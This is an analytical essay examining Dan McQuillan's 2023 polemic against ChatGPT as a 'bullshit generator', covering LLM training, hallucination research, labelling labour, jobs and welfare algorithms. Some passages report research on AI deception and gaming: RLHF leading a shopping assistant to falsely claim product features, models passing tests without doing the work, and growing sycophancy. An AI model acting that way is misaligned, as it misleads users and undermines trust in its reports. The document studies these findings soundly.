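# Dan McQuillan's "We come to bury ChatGPT, not to praise it"

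## The essay, its author and the book behind it

*We come to bury ChatGPT, not to praise it* is a polemical essay of about 1,200 words by Dan McQuillan, then a lecturer in creative and social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London. He posted it on his blog on 6 February 2023. McQuillan calls ChatGPT a "bullshit generator", treats it as the latest round of a class war that began with the industrial revolution, and urges readers to resist AI instead of chatting with it.

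The American company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT two months before McQuillan's post, on 30 November 2022 (Leaver and Srdarov, 2023, *ChatGPT Isn't Magic*). Google announced its rival product, Bard, on the day of the post. Journalists and academics were writing a great deal about ChatGPT, some of it delighted and some alarmed, and McQuillan had little patience with either kind. He wrote that even worried articles about the end of human creativity worked as publicity for OpenAI.

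### What kind of machine ChatGPT is

A large language model (LLM), the sort of program on which OpenAI built ChatGPT, is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. (These are actually tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words.) The model's error is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the word that did follow. In McQuillan's example, "The cat sat on the [BLANK]", if the next word is "mat", the error using natural logarithms is about 0.7 if the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process with more text.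 To write, the chatbot picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

That procedure does not check sentences against the facts they describe, and it favors true sentences only to the extent that they are common in the training text. Others had complained of this before McQuillan. AlSweigart's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans AI-generated answers*, a December 2022 thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes a news report that traced the models' "fluent bullshit" to their reliance on statistical regularities.

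A model fresh from this training continues text rather than answering questions. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) describes an older raw model, very hard to converse with, that felt far more like ChatGPT after a team at the software company Databricks gave it a little further training on examples of prompts and good replies. OpenAI added another step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences as a score, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

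McQuillan describes RLHF as a "monitoring system" meant to keep the output relevant and decent. This is slightly inaccurate, since RLHF changes the model's own parameters rather than monitoring the model. His main point still holds, because RLHF starts from patterns the model learned from the raw internet and needs people to do the rating.

ChatGPT is a generative system, which Willison (2024) defines as a machine learning system that can generate new content, such as text, images or audio. Most of McQuillan's earlier work concerned predictive systems, which score or classify people. In *Towards an anti-fascist AI* (2019), a talk he gave at Goldsmiths, he explains their mathematics with a school exercise, fitting a straight line to scattered points. The method of least squares picks the line y = a + bx that minimises the sum of the squared gaps, Σ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)². Machine learning does something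 similar on a larger scale. It turns each case into a list of numbers, treats the list as a point in a space of many dimensions, and searches for a boundary that separates one class of points from another. The system then classifies a new benefit applicant as a fraud risk if their point falls on the wrong side of the boundary.

One of his examples of how this can go wrong is NarxCare, an American platform that gives doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Vets often prescribe opioids for sick dogs, and they write the prescription in the owner's name. In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (2022), McQuillan reports that the system wrongly counted these prescriptions as the owner's own, and that hospitals and doctors refused painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis.

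The essay's most vivid example of harm involves a predictive system rather than a chatbot. Social security officials kick open a single mother's front door after an algorithm has marked her as a probable fraudster. McQuillan connects this example to chatbots by saying that the trouble lies in trusting "any form of machine learning", but a reader could accept everything he reports about fraud scores and still want to know why a program that writes paragraphs should have the same effects.

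### McQuillan and *Resisting AI*

McQuillan trained as a physicist, with a degree from Oxford and a doctorate in experimental particle physics from Imperial College London, according to Goldsmiths' *Resisting AI*, a notice of his book. He then worked with people with learning disabilities and in mental health advocacy, and founded Multikulti, a multilingual website for asylum seekers and refugees, according to Monoskop's wiki entry *Dan McQuillan*. He joined Amnesty International as its global web manager and set up a directorate for electronic communications. His staff profile, Goldsmiths' *Dr Dan McQuillan*, also lists digital work in Britain's National Health Service and a citizen science project in Kosovo. The announcement of a March 2026 talk, *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum*, gives his newer title, Senior Lecturer in Critical AI.

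Both halves of that career show in his writing. He explains neural networks through curve fitting, and the people in his examples are mostly welfare claimants, patients and migrants.

*Resisting AI*, a 190-page book, came out on 15 July 2022, four and a half months before ChatGPT. George (2024), in a review also called *Resisting AI*, counts seven chapters, four of analysis and three about resistance. Some of the book's ideas are older. McQuillan's publication list at Goldsmiths includes an article on "algorithmic states of exception" from 2015 and one on people's councils from 2018.

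McQuillan argues in the book that AI extends existing bureaucracy, deepens the exclusions it produces, and so suits authoritarian politics. He sets out the reasoning in the extract on human disposability, which he adapted from the book for the magazine *Logic*. After the financial crash of 2008, governments cut public services just as more people needed them, and officials hoped that software would close the gap. Software that ranks and classifies is well suited to rationing because it can quickly divide claimants into the deserving and the undeserving. A person can lose a service by crossing a statistical threshold without ever learning that it existed. McQuillan calls this a partial "state of exception", after the legal term for a suspension of ordinary law in an emergency. He expects the practice to spread from refugees and claimants to everyone else, and warns that in a severe enough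 crisis it could merge with ideas of racial superiority.

McQuillan cites documented cases of scoring and exclusion, but his evidence for the last step is weaker. There he relies on a forecast and on the origin of correlation and regression in the work of the Victorian eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson.

By "anti-fascist", in the book's subtitle, McQuillan means that social and technical arrangements should protect people against a drift towards fascism before it arrives, since opposing it afterwards is, in his words, "far too late". "I'm not saying AI is fascist", he told Computer Weekly in its 2023 *AI interview*. He claims instead that a technology which categorises people and assigns blame suits the sort of answers that far-right populists give. His view of AI has hardened since the 2019 talk, in which he proposed that "we need to develop an antifascist AI", with marginalised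 groups at the centre of the work. By the 2023 interview he would "basically write off AI as we currently know it", at least under present social arrangements.

Not all reviewers were convinced by the link between the mathematics and the politics. Stürmer and Carrigan (2023), in a review of *Resisting AI* for the London School of Economics, thought that the book raised important concerns but lacked the detailed technical analysis needed to support its claims about social effects. The essay has the same problem, and adds to it by applying the argument to a kind of system that the extract in *Logic* barely covers.

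### Three versions in five days

The essay appeared three times in its first week. It was first a blog post, on 6 February. The online magazine Vice ran it on 9 February as "ChatGPT Is a Bullshit Generator Waging Class War", a title that states the political claim. McQuillan's version for Transforming Society (2023), his book publisher's blog, followed on 10 February.

The publisher's version is close to the original, but some of the cuts matter. It drops the remark that breathless press coverage works as free publicity, though the editors' introduction still asks readers to question "our breathless responses". It keeps the claim that the model's reasoning is "shallow" but cuts the support for it. In the blog post, McQuillan says that the model answers 24 × 18 well and 23 × 18 badly because it relies on how often things occur together in the training data. The publisher's version also changes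 "Russian attacks on Ukraine" to "developments in the Ukraine conflict".

There is also one new sentence, in which McQuillan says that by making language models normal in everyday use, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard guarantee "harmful downstream application in health, education and welfare". The original doesn't mention Bard, which is unsurprising given its date. The addition helps the argument by explaining how text generators could come to be used in the public services where McQuillan had found predictive systems doing harm, but it gives no example of a language model doing harm there.

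All of McQuillan's versions keep the title's joke, which plays on Mark Antony's funeral speech in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*. Antony tells the crowd, "I come to bury Caesar, not to praise him", and then praises Caesar so effectively that the crowd turns on his killers. McQuillan means the line literally. Later in the essay he argues that writers should stop balancing AI's harms against its "alleged potential for good", because the harms are proven and the benefits are speculative. The parallel with Caesar's funeral is inexact, since ChatGPT was gaining users and OpenAI was raising billions of dollars.

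### The course of the argument

McQuillan begins by arguing that ChatGPT guesses words without understanding them, so the more plausible it sounds, the harder its errors are to spot. Keeping it presentable takes hidden, badly paid labour, and he cites the outsourced workers in Kenya who tagged obscene material for $2 an hour. Enthusiasts still see in it the beginnings of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to match people across most intellectual tasks. McQuillan ties this idea to the rankings of human intelligence that served empire. He argues that institutions and governments invest because they want software good enough to replace workers or make their jobs less secure, and because AI automates the harm that officials already do under austerity, meaning years of restricted public spending. He sees the reply that ChatGPT is here to stay as a form of hopelessness, which he calls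 "AI realism". He proposes instead to develop technology that starts from community needs and from care, through local democratic assemblies called people's councils.

These steps depend on one another less than the pace of the prose suggests. If ChatGPT became perfectly reliable, the complaint about errors would no longer apply, but the complaint about insecure work would remain and might well get stronger. A machine that knows nothing can still weaken an employee's bargaining position if the employer believes in it.

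McQuillan uses the words "supremacist", "eugenicist" and "class war" in the essay, but not some of the labels that readers now attach to him. He does not write "neoliberal", "far right", "AI safety" or "capitalism", and "fascist" appears only where the publisher's blog prints his book's subtitle. Those labels come from other sources, such as his 2019 talk, which has a section headed "far right" and likens AI's way of optimising to neoliberal faith in markets. The essay also doesn't name existential risk, the possibility that AI might destroy humanity or its prospects. Five months later, he dismissed it as "a bullshit concern" in an article about his book (McQuillan and Megson-Smith, 2023).

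### Early circulation

People began quoting the post on the day it went up. Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland who writes about digital publishing, quoted the sentence about technologies "good enough to replace human workers" in a note with the same title as the essay (Bjarnason, 2023). HOLO's *It's Not Time to Chat with AI, But to Resist it* (2023), a notice of the same date, quoted the insults and the passage against balance. Iffy Books, an activist bookshop in Philadelphia, printed the blog text as a pamphlet with the shop's address on the back and a link to the original.

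Podcasts brought McQuillan's argument to more people, but mostly as the argument of his book. The notes to *Why We Must Resist AI w/ Dan McQuillan* (2023), an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* from 9 March, introduce him as the author of *Resisting AI* and do not mention the essay. McQuillan and Megson-Smith report 37,000 downloads for his episode of *TrashFuture* and 12,000 plays for one of *This Machine Kills*, citing both as signs of the book's reach. The *This Machine Kills* episode dates from 2022, before the essay existed. No comparable count exists for the essay.

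The essay's best-known phrase, "bullshit generator", is also hard to trace. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on truth and language models, discusses it as a description of ChatGPT and credits it to a 2023 article by Deepak, without mentioning McQuillan in that passage.

In a short early post about the essay, Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, objected that the police raids, racism and low pay it describes are properties of society at large, and that better AI will have to wait for a better society. McQuillan would accept much of this, since he told Computer Weekly that he analyses AI as "a kind of radical continuity" with the way society already works. But he thinks people should push back against the technology now, while they build the alternatives.

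## The claim that ChatGPT is a "bullshit generator"

McQuillan did not coin "bullshit generator", his best-known phrase. In December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called it the greatest bullshitter ever. A month later, in The Markup's interview *Decoding the Hype About AI*, Narayanan explained that they meant the term "not in a normative sense but in a relatively precise sense". He said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to produce plausible text, and that its true statements were a side effect.

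The precise sense of "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt defines it as speech meant to persuade and produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't, and will say true things when that helps them persuade.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advised against using ChatGPT for education or health questions, because a reader can't tell which answers are wrong without already knowing the subject. But they thought such a model could be extremely useful for tasks where the user can easily check the answer, such as finding a bug in a program, and for tasks where truth doesn't matter, such as writing fiction. They thought the same of a few tasks, such as translation, where the training text contains a source of truth, since many web pages exist in more than one language.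 McQuillan starts from the same description of ChatGPT but concludes that people should refuse it altogether.

### From guessing words to doing harm

McQuillan's essay gets there in four steps, which he runs together in two paragraphs:

1. A language model learns only to guess words.
2. It therefore has no idea whether anything it produces is true, and asserts everything with the same confidence.
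3. Further optimisation makes the text more plausible, so the remaining errors are harder to spot.
4. The model therefore does more harm as it improves.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from guessing words to having no idea about anything. A training objective determines how a model is scored but doesn't specify what the model must learn to score well. A program that reliably completes "The capital of Australia is" correctly has stored the fact in some form. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted evidence of this in 2022. When researchers asked a language model to judge its own proposed answers, it did far better than chance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that people also produce one word at a time, and that from a purely statistical point of view the "autocomplete" description is no more significant than that.

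The last step also needs more support than McQuillan gives it. An answer misleads someone when it is wrong and the reader fails to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that a crude model is wrong 20% of the time and readers miss half of its errors, so 10% of its answers mislead. If a better model is wrong 4% of the time and readers miss 90% of its errors, 3.6% of its answers mislead. The better model misleads less often overall, even though each of its errors is more dangerous. McQuillan's conclusion would still follow if plausibility improved much faster than accuracy, or if people came to rely on the better model so much more, and for more important decisions, that the total harm rose. The second possibility seems more serious to me, but it depends on how people use the model, and the essay treats it as a consequence of how the model works.

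### 24 × 18 and 23 × 18

McQuillan's one piece of technical evidence for shallow reasoning is that ChatGPT supposedly handles 24 × 18 easily but has trouble with 23 × 18. This example almost certainly comes from *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), which opens with a comparison of 24 and 23 and uses 23 × 18 = 414 to explain its method.

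Razeghi and colleagues wanted to know whether language models had learned arithmetic or had merely absorbed it from sums they had seen. They needed models whose training text was public, which ruled out OpenAI's, and chose three from the research group EleutherAI, the largest of them GPT-J-6B, with six billion parameters. They counted how often each number occurred in the 800-gigabyte training collection. Then they gave the models a few solved examples followed by a new question, multiplying numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. Their measure was a performance gap,

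Δ = Acc(top 10%) − Acc(bottom 10%),

the difference in accuracy between the tenth of numbers that were most frequent in the training text and the tenth that were least frequent. A model that had really learned to multiply should have a gap near zero.

With two solved examples to go on, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Averaged over all the multipliers tested, its accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23. *Pythia* (2023), a study of a family of models of different sizes, found the same correlation in the larger models. Those below a billion parameters did badly at the task however common the numbers were.

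This was good evidence about the models of 2022, though it is a correlation and may arise partly because common numbers are often small or round and so easier to multiply. None of these researchers tested ChatGPT, so their results were not evidence about it. Razeghi and colleagues concluded only that their results "raise the question of how much models actually generalize". McQuillan treated that question as a finding about ChatGPT, a different and larger system.

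### What the models can do in 2026

The finding does not hold for current models. Developers now follow word prediction with a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Unlike next-word prediction, this gives the model a training signal that depends on being right. The signal is imperfect, since a model that passes the tests without doing the work earns the same reward. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-open problems.

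*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, cites AI-assisted and formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formal version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Formal verification matters here because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, unlike McQuillan's "sense-making filter", the reader who accepts whatever sounds right. The frequency of associations in old text also cannot account for a proof that nobody had written. One may still doubt that these systems understand mathematics as people do, but "shallow heuristics" is no longer a tenable description of what they do.

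McQuillan's other technical complaints have aged similarly. He wrote that a chatbot can draw only on the text it saw in training, cannot cite its sources and is useless on recent events. Chatbots now search the web and give references. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of models that search, found citations that misrepresent their source in only 1.0% of answers from the lightest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and in 1.8% of those from GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model. The models still sometimes failed to use evidence their own searches had found. The experimental format may also have made the models look more reliable than they are. Requiring a fixed answer line cut the GPT model's rate of endorsing false claims by 17.5 percentage points, so such endorsements are probably more common in ordinary conversation.

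Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* shows what remains of the problem for British users. It is the first report from a benchmark run by the fact-checking charity, whose staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers gave outdated policies or figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Someone who believed such an answer about asylum support or another entitlement could lose money, a harm similar to the one McQuillan had in mind.

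Kelly and colleagues measured how reliably strong models answer easy questions. They wrote 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, and grouped them in families of four similar prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They succeeded at least once on every family, but every time on only 85.8% of families, on average. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception. A person who sees a model solve a problem once can easily overestimate how often it will solve similar ones.

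### Why confident errors persist

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI or did so when they wrote it with a Georgia Tech colleague, gives the clearest account of where such errors come from. Their argument does not depend on next-word prediction at all. They imagine sorting plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and then using a model's own probabilities to decide which is which, in a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. They prove that

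err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements it misclassifies in the test, and δ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are, which tends to be small after the first stage of training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones must often generate wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, then by the paper's estimate a model that has only been through the first stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

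A model could avoid all this by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because of how they are usually tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, the average becomes p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and guessing scores better than abstaining only when the guess is more likely right than wrong.

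*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall by the independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. When it did not give the right answer, it therefore gave a wrong one roughly seven times in ten. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one only 11% of the time, because it declined to answer far more often than Claude did. Those two figures imply an accuracy of about 59%, which is lower than Claude's.

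A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) had reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as right on its hard questions. The company has since removed the questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than the scores suggest. Some error will remain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, though the proof doesn't establish how frequent the errors will be or whether the model will indicate uncertainty. The difference between Claude and Gemini shows that developers have a good deal of control over whether a model indicates uncertainty. McQuillan wrote that ChatGPT makes baseless assertions with unfailing confidence "because that's what it's designed to do". In 2026 this is still a fair criticism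 of some designs, but language models don't have to be built that way.

### Does human feedback make "a better brand of bullshit"?

McQuillan also argues that RLHF, the training on people's ratings, cannot change the fact that the model learned its patterns from the raw internet, "including all the ravings and conspiracy theories". He says users can bring these back out with a little ingenuity. But RLHF's effect is more than superficial, since Kalai and colleagues cite research in which it and related methods reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

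His phrase "a better brand of bullshit" has found support from another direction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, set out to measure Frankfurt's indifference to truth. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and take the probability p that it assigns to a statement as its internal belief. Then they record whether it asserts the statement in conversation (y = 1) or denies it (y = 0), and calculate a Bullshit Index,

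BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between the two. An honest speaker and a consistent liar both score near 0, because what they say depends on what they believe. A score near 1 means that belief makes almost no difference to what the model says.

In one experiment, a small model, Llama-3-8b, assisted a shopper who wanted a product with a particular feature. Before RLHF, the model claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it had been told otherwise, and in 20.9% of cases where it had no information. After RLHF aimed at the shopper's immediate satisfaction, the figures were 67.9% and 84.5%. The researchers found that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, though not much more confused about it.

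The indifference Liang and colleagues found is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, but it counts against the way McQuillan uses the word. He says that ChatGPT "has no idea about anything at all" and also that it is a worse bullshitter than any human egoist. Liang and colleagues could detect indifference only because the model had something like a belief to be indifferent to. Not everyone would grant it beliefs. Liang and colleagues mention Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who instead define a language model's bullshit by its designers' intentions. The indifference also came from a particular reward that people chose, in two small and now old models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

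*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and that a model can learn to sound confident instead of being accurate. Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague recently retested 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 newer models. The Russian journalist Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), reports that nearly half the quirks had practically gone, and that the newest models hardly ever cite works that don't exist. Three quirks had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user. If the remaining errors are increasingly the ones that please people, McQuillan's worry about plausibility is still partly justified.

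### The workers behind the safety filter

McQuillan moves straight from RLHF to the workers in Kenya, but they were doing a different job. Perrigo (2023) explains in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation, that OpenAI wanted labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train a separate detector. The detector would check ChatGPT's output and block toxic text before it reached the user. McQuillan inaccurately calls RLHF a "monitoring system", but the term describes this detector fairly well.

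From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen people in Kenya did the labelling. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, so McQuillan's "$2/hour" was the top of the range. Junior labellers, who made up most of the group, took home at most $1.44, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. But Sama told TIME that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, that the $12.50 also covered its other costs, and that it asked for 70 passages per nine-hour shift. Three employees remembered between 150 and 250 passages per shift.

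All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one called it "torture". Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. Most of the labellers then moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. McQuillan calls such labour "precaritised 'ghost work'", meaning insecure and mostly unseen work on which AI products depend, and the term fits this case.

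McQuillan goes further and says that any real-world system will require such low-paid labour. One contract is not enough to show that, and the low pay was probably a choice. OpenAI was reportedly discussing a $10 billion investment from Microsoft when the article appeared, and could easily have paid three dozen people several times as much. If anything, that makes the conduct look worse, but it is a criticism of two companies and the labour market they used.

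### A technical sense and a social sense

Four months after the essay, McQuillan (2023) restated the charge in *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, written for *The Sociological Review*'s magazine. He called language models "bullshit engines" in two senses. In the technical sense, they generate plausible text "blindly" from statistical patterns, without a model of causes or real meanings. In the social sense, they resemble "marketing and middle management" because their apparently reasoned arguments are completely detached from lived experience.

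The technical sense mostly no longer applies, for the reasons above. Whether the social sense holds without it depends on what McQuillan means by detachment. If he means that the machine has not lived, he is right, but this has little to do with bullshit. A correct proof or an accurate account of the rules on housing benefit does not become bullshit because its author lacks life experience. The comparison with marketing suggests a better explanation. Marketing staff have lives like anyone else's and may know what is wrong with a product, but their copy is bullshit because someone pays them to sell. The shopping assistant in Liang and colleagues' experiment was trained under a similar incentive and produced similar results.

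Read that way, the social sense still holds, and it applies even more strongly to models that know more, since a well-informed salesman is more persuasive. But it becomes a claim about who deploys a model and what they reward it for, which somebody would have to check in each case. "Bullshit generator" would be a fair name for a chatbot that a council has set up to discourage benefit claims, but might not be for one that a welfare adviser uses to find the relevant regulation, if the adviser then checks the answer.

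Carrigan, who co-wrote the London School of Economics review of McQuillan's book, has since warned other critics against basing their arguments on what machines cannot do. He made the point in an October 2025 blog post, *Why we need a better critical theory of LLMs*, which does not mention McQuillan and uses the songwriter Nick Cave as its example. Cave had written that songs arise out of suffering and that "Data doesn't suffer", so ChatGPT could only ever produce a kind of burlesque. Carrigan admires the writing but calls the position "last redoubt humanism". He argues that it rests claims about human creativity on one kind of creative work, and that those claims fail once enough people think a model has matched the standard there. He would rather ask what social relations people want to sustain, and which creative practices support those relations.

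The multiplication example was a defence of this sort, and it no longer works. McQuillan's appeal to lived experience is uncomfortably close to Cave's appeal to suffering, and may soon stop persuading readers who find a chatbot's advice useful. His complaint about the Kenyan labellers' pay is safer because it doesn't depend on ChatGPT's limitations.

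## The claim that ChatGPT serves austerity, insecure work and the far right

McQuillan writes that institutions and governments invest in AI because they hope to replace workers "or, more importantly, to precaritise them and undermine them". Precaritising people means making their work or income less secure, whether or not they lose their jobs.

McQuillan had already written in the introduction to *Resisting AI* that AI "doesn't so much lead to a loss of jobs" as to more casual and precarious work. He later came to expect heavy job losses too. According to the long extracts in Belshaw's *A vector for deciding who is disposable*, his November 2023 blog post "AI as Algorithmic Thatcherism" argued that employers would use AI's "shoddy emulation of real tasks" as an excuse to cut staff. The software is much better now, which makes replacing workers outright more plausible than McQuillan allowed.

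### Jobs lost

Software that helps workers has no fixed effect on how many of them an employer needs. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan cites a study in which AI assistance raised the number of issues that customer support staff resolved per hour by 15%. At that rate, an employer can handle the same number of enquiries with 1/1.15, or 87%, of the staff. But if lower costs bring in 15% more enquiries, the employer needs as many staff as before.

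The effect is still hard to find across whole economies. Punongbayan reports that in June 2026 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, and that an International Labour Organization review found only limited displacement. Young workers may be an exception. A Stanford study of American payrolls up to June 2026 found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers in other occupations, largely because firms were hiring fewer of them. The researchers describe this pattern but do not claim to prove that AI caused it.

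Call centres are a harder test, since chatbots can answer customers fluently. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data company Revelio Labs reports that call centres worldwide employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the 62 earlier quarterly readings since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

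Yet the Philippine industry association says that its contact centres and business process firms grew by about 60,000 workers, or 3.7%, in 2025, to 1.68 million. Both figures can be right if companies in rich countries are cutting call centre jobs and sending some of the remaining work abroad. AI may even help them move work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when software smooths out language differences.

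That growth may not last. Ammachchi (2026) reported in *The Philippine Paradox* that by July 2026 the industry's job growth was slowing while its export revenue was still rising. The association has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, although Punongbayan thinks the cut looks partly like a correction of ambitious expectations.

An industry can also shrink for reasons other than automation. Jamaica's outsourcing sector lost a third of its jobs in two years, and the head of its trade association blamed low productivity, a shortage of workers and a hurricane, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). The industry has reasons to prefer that explanation because it is trying to attract clients, though the hurricane did happen.

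### Jobs made less secure

Precaritisation is harder to count, because someone who accepts a worse contract for fear of a chatbot still counts as employed in official statistics. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for signs of it in pay and hours. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2%. But they studied only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, in a country with strong unions, so the result may not apply to call-centre workers in Manila.

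The findings on people who leave call centres are closer to what McQuillan predicted. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who left went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Because they still have work, unemployment figures would not reflect their lower pay. The timing suggests that chatbots played a part, but doesn't show how large.

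*AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) describes outsourcing workers in the Philippine city of Davao who use AI to reply faster, correct their grammar and cope with heavy workloads. They work demanding shifts for low wages, and they fear that the same tools will eventually replace them. The customer support study also found that less experienced staff gained the most from AI. This is good for beginners, but it narrows the skill gap that lets experienced staff ask for higher pay.

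How far an employer can exploit this depends on whether the workers can bargain. In his review of *Resisting AI*, Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, calls the Writers Guild of America strike the closest thing to a major victory against corporate AI since ChatGPT appeared, and credits old-fashioned trade unionism for it.

McQuillan was probably right that more people would face insecure work than be replaced, but the evidence so far is mostly about workers' fears and lower pay after a change of job. It does not yet support his stronger prediction, in McQuillan (2025), *Labour's AI Action Plan*, that employers would use AI to "pare away employment protections".

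### Welfare algorithms

McQuillan also makes a political charge about the state, calling contemporary AI "an assemblage for automatising administrative violence and amplifying austerity". By administrative violence he means the harm officials do through routine decisions, such as wrongly stopping a benefit. His example, a raid on a single mother's home, is hard to check because he doesn't name her, the country or the system. In June 2023 he cited *Suspicion Machines*, an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports into welfare scoring, but it came out a month after the essay.

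The Dutch childcare benefits affair is much better documented. Between 2005 and 2019 the tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud and made them repay their childcare allowances, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but they couldn't see the reasons for the scores. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

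McQuillan writes that an algorithm falsely labelled tens of thousands of people as fraudsters. This puts too much of the blame on the algorithm, because the wrongful accusations began eight years before the authority introduced it. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents for using a childminding agency under suspicion. The debts were ruinous because the authority demanded the entire allowance back from parents who had failed to document a small part of their costs.

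Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts by simple averaging, not machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. Their average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights without work. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

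In "AI as Algorithmic Thatcherism", McQuillan writes that cases "from Australia to the Netherlands" have proven what happens when governments unleash machine learning on welfare, but the Australian system did not use machine learning. He was more careful in his book, where he says that some of his case studies are "precursor algorithmic systems" rather than machine learning.

The mistake matters because McQuillan's *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI* denies that these are bad uses of an otherwise productive technology. If dividing by 26 can do so much damage, the harm doesn't depend on neural networks or decision boundaries. Moynihan's *Robodebt* describes how Australian officials and the press confused overpayments with deliberate fraud, and quotes a minister who warned claimants on television that they might end up in prison. The law professor Michele Gilman finds similar attitudes in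 the United States. In *How algorithms to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor*, she writes that officials too often assume that computers are magic and that fraud among the poor is endemic.

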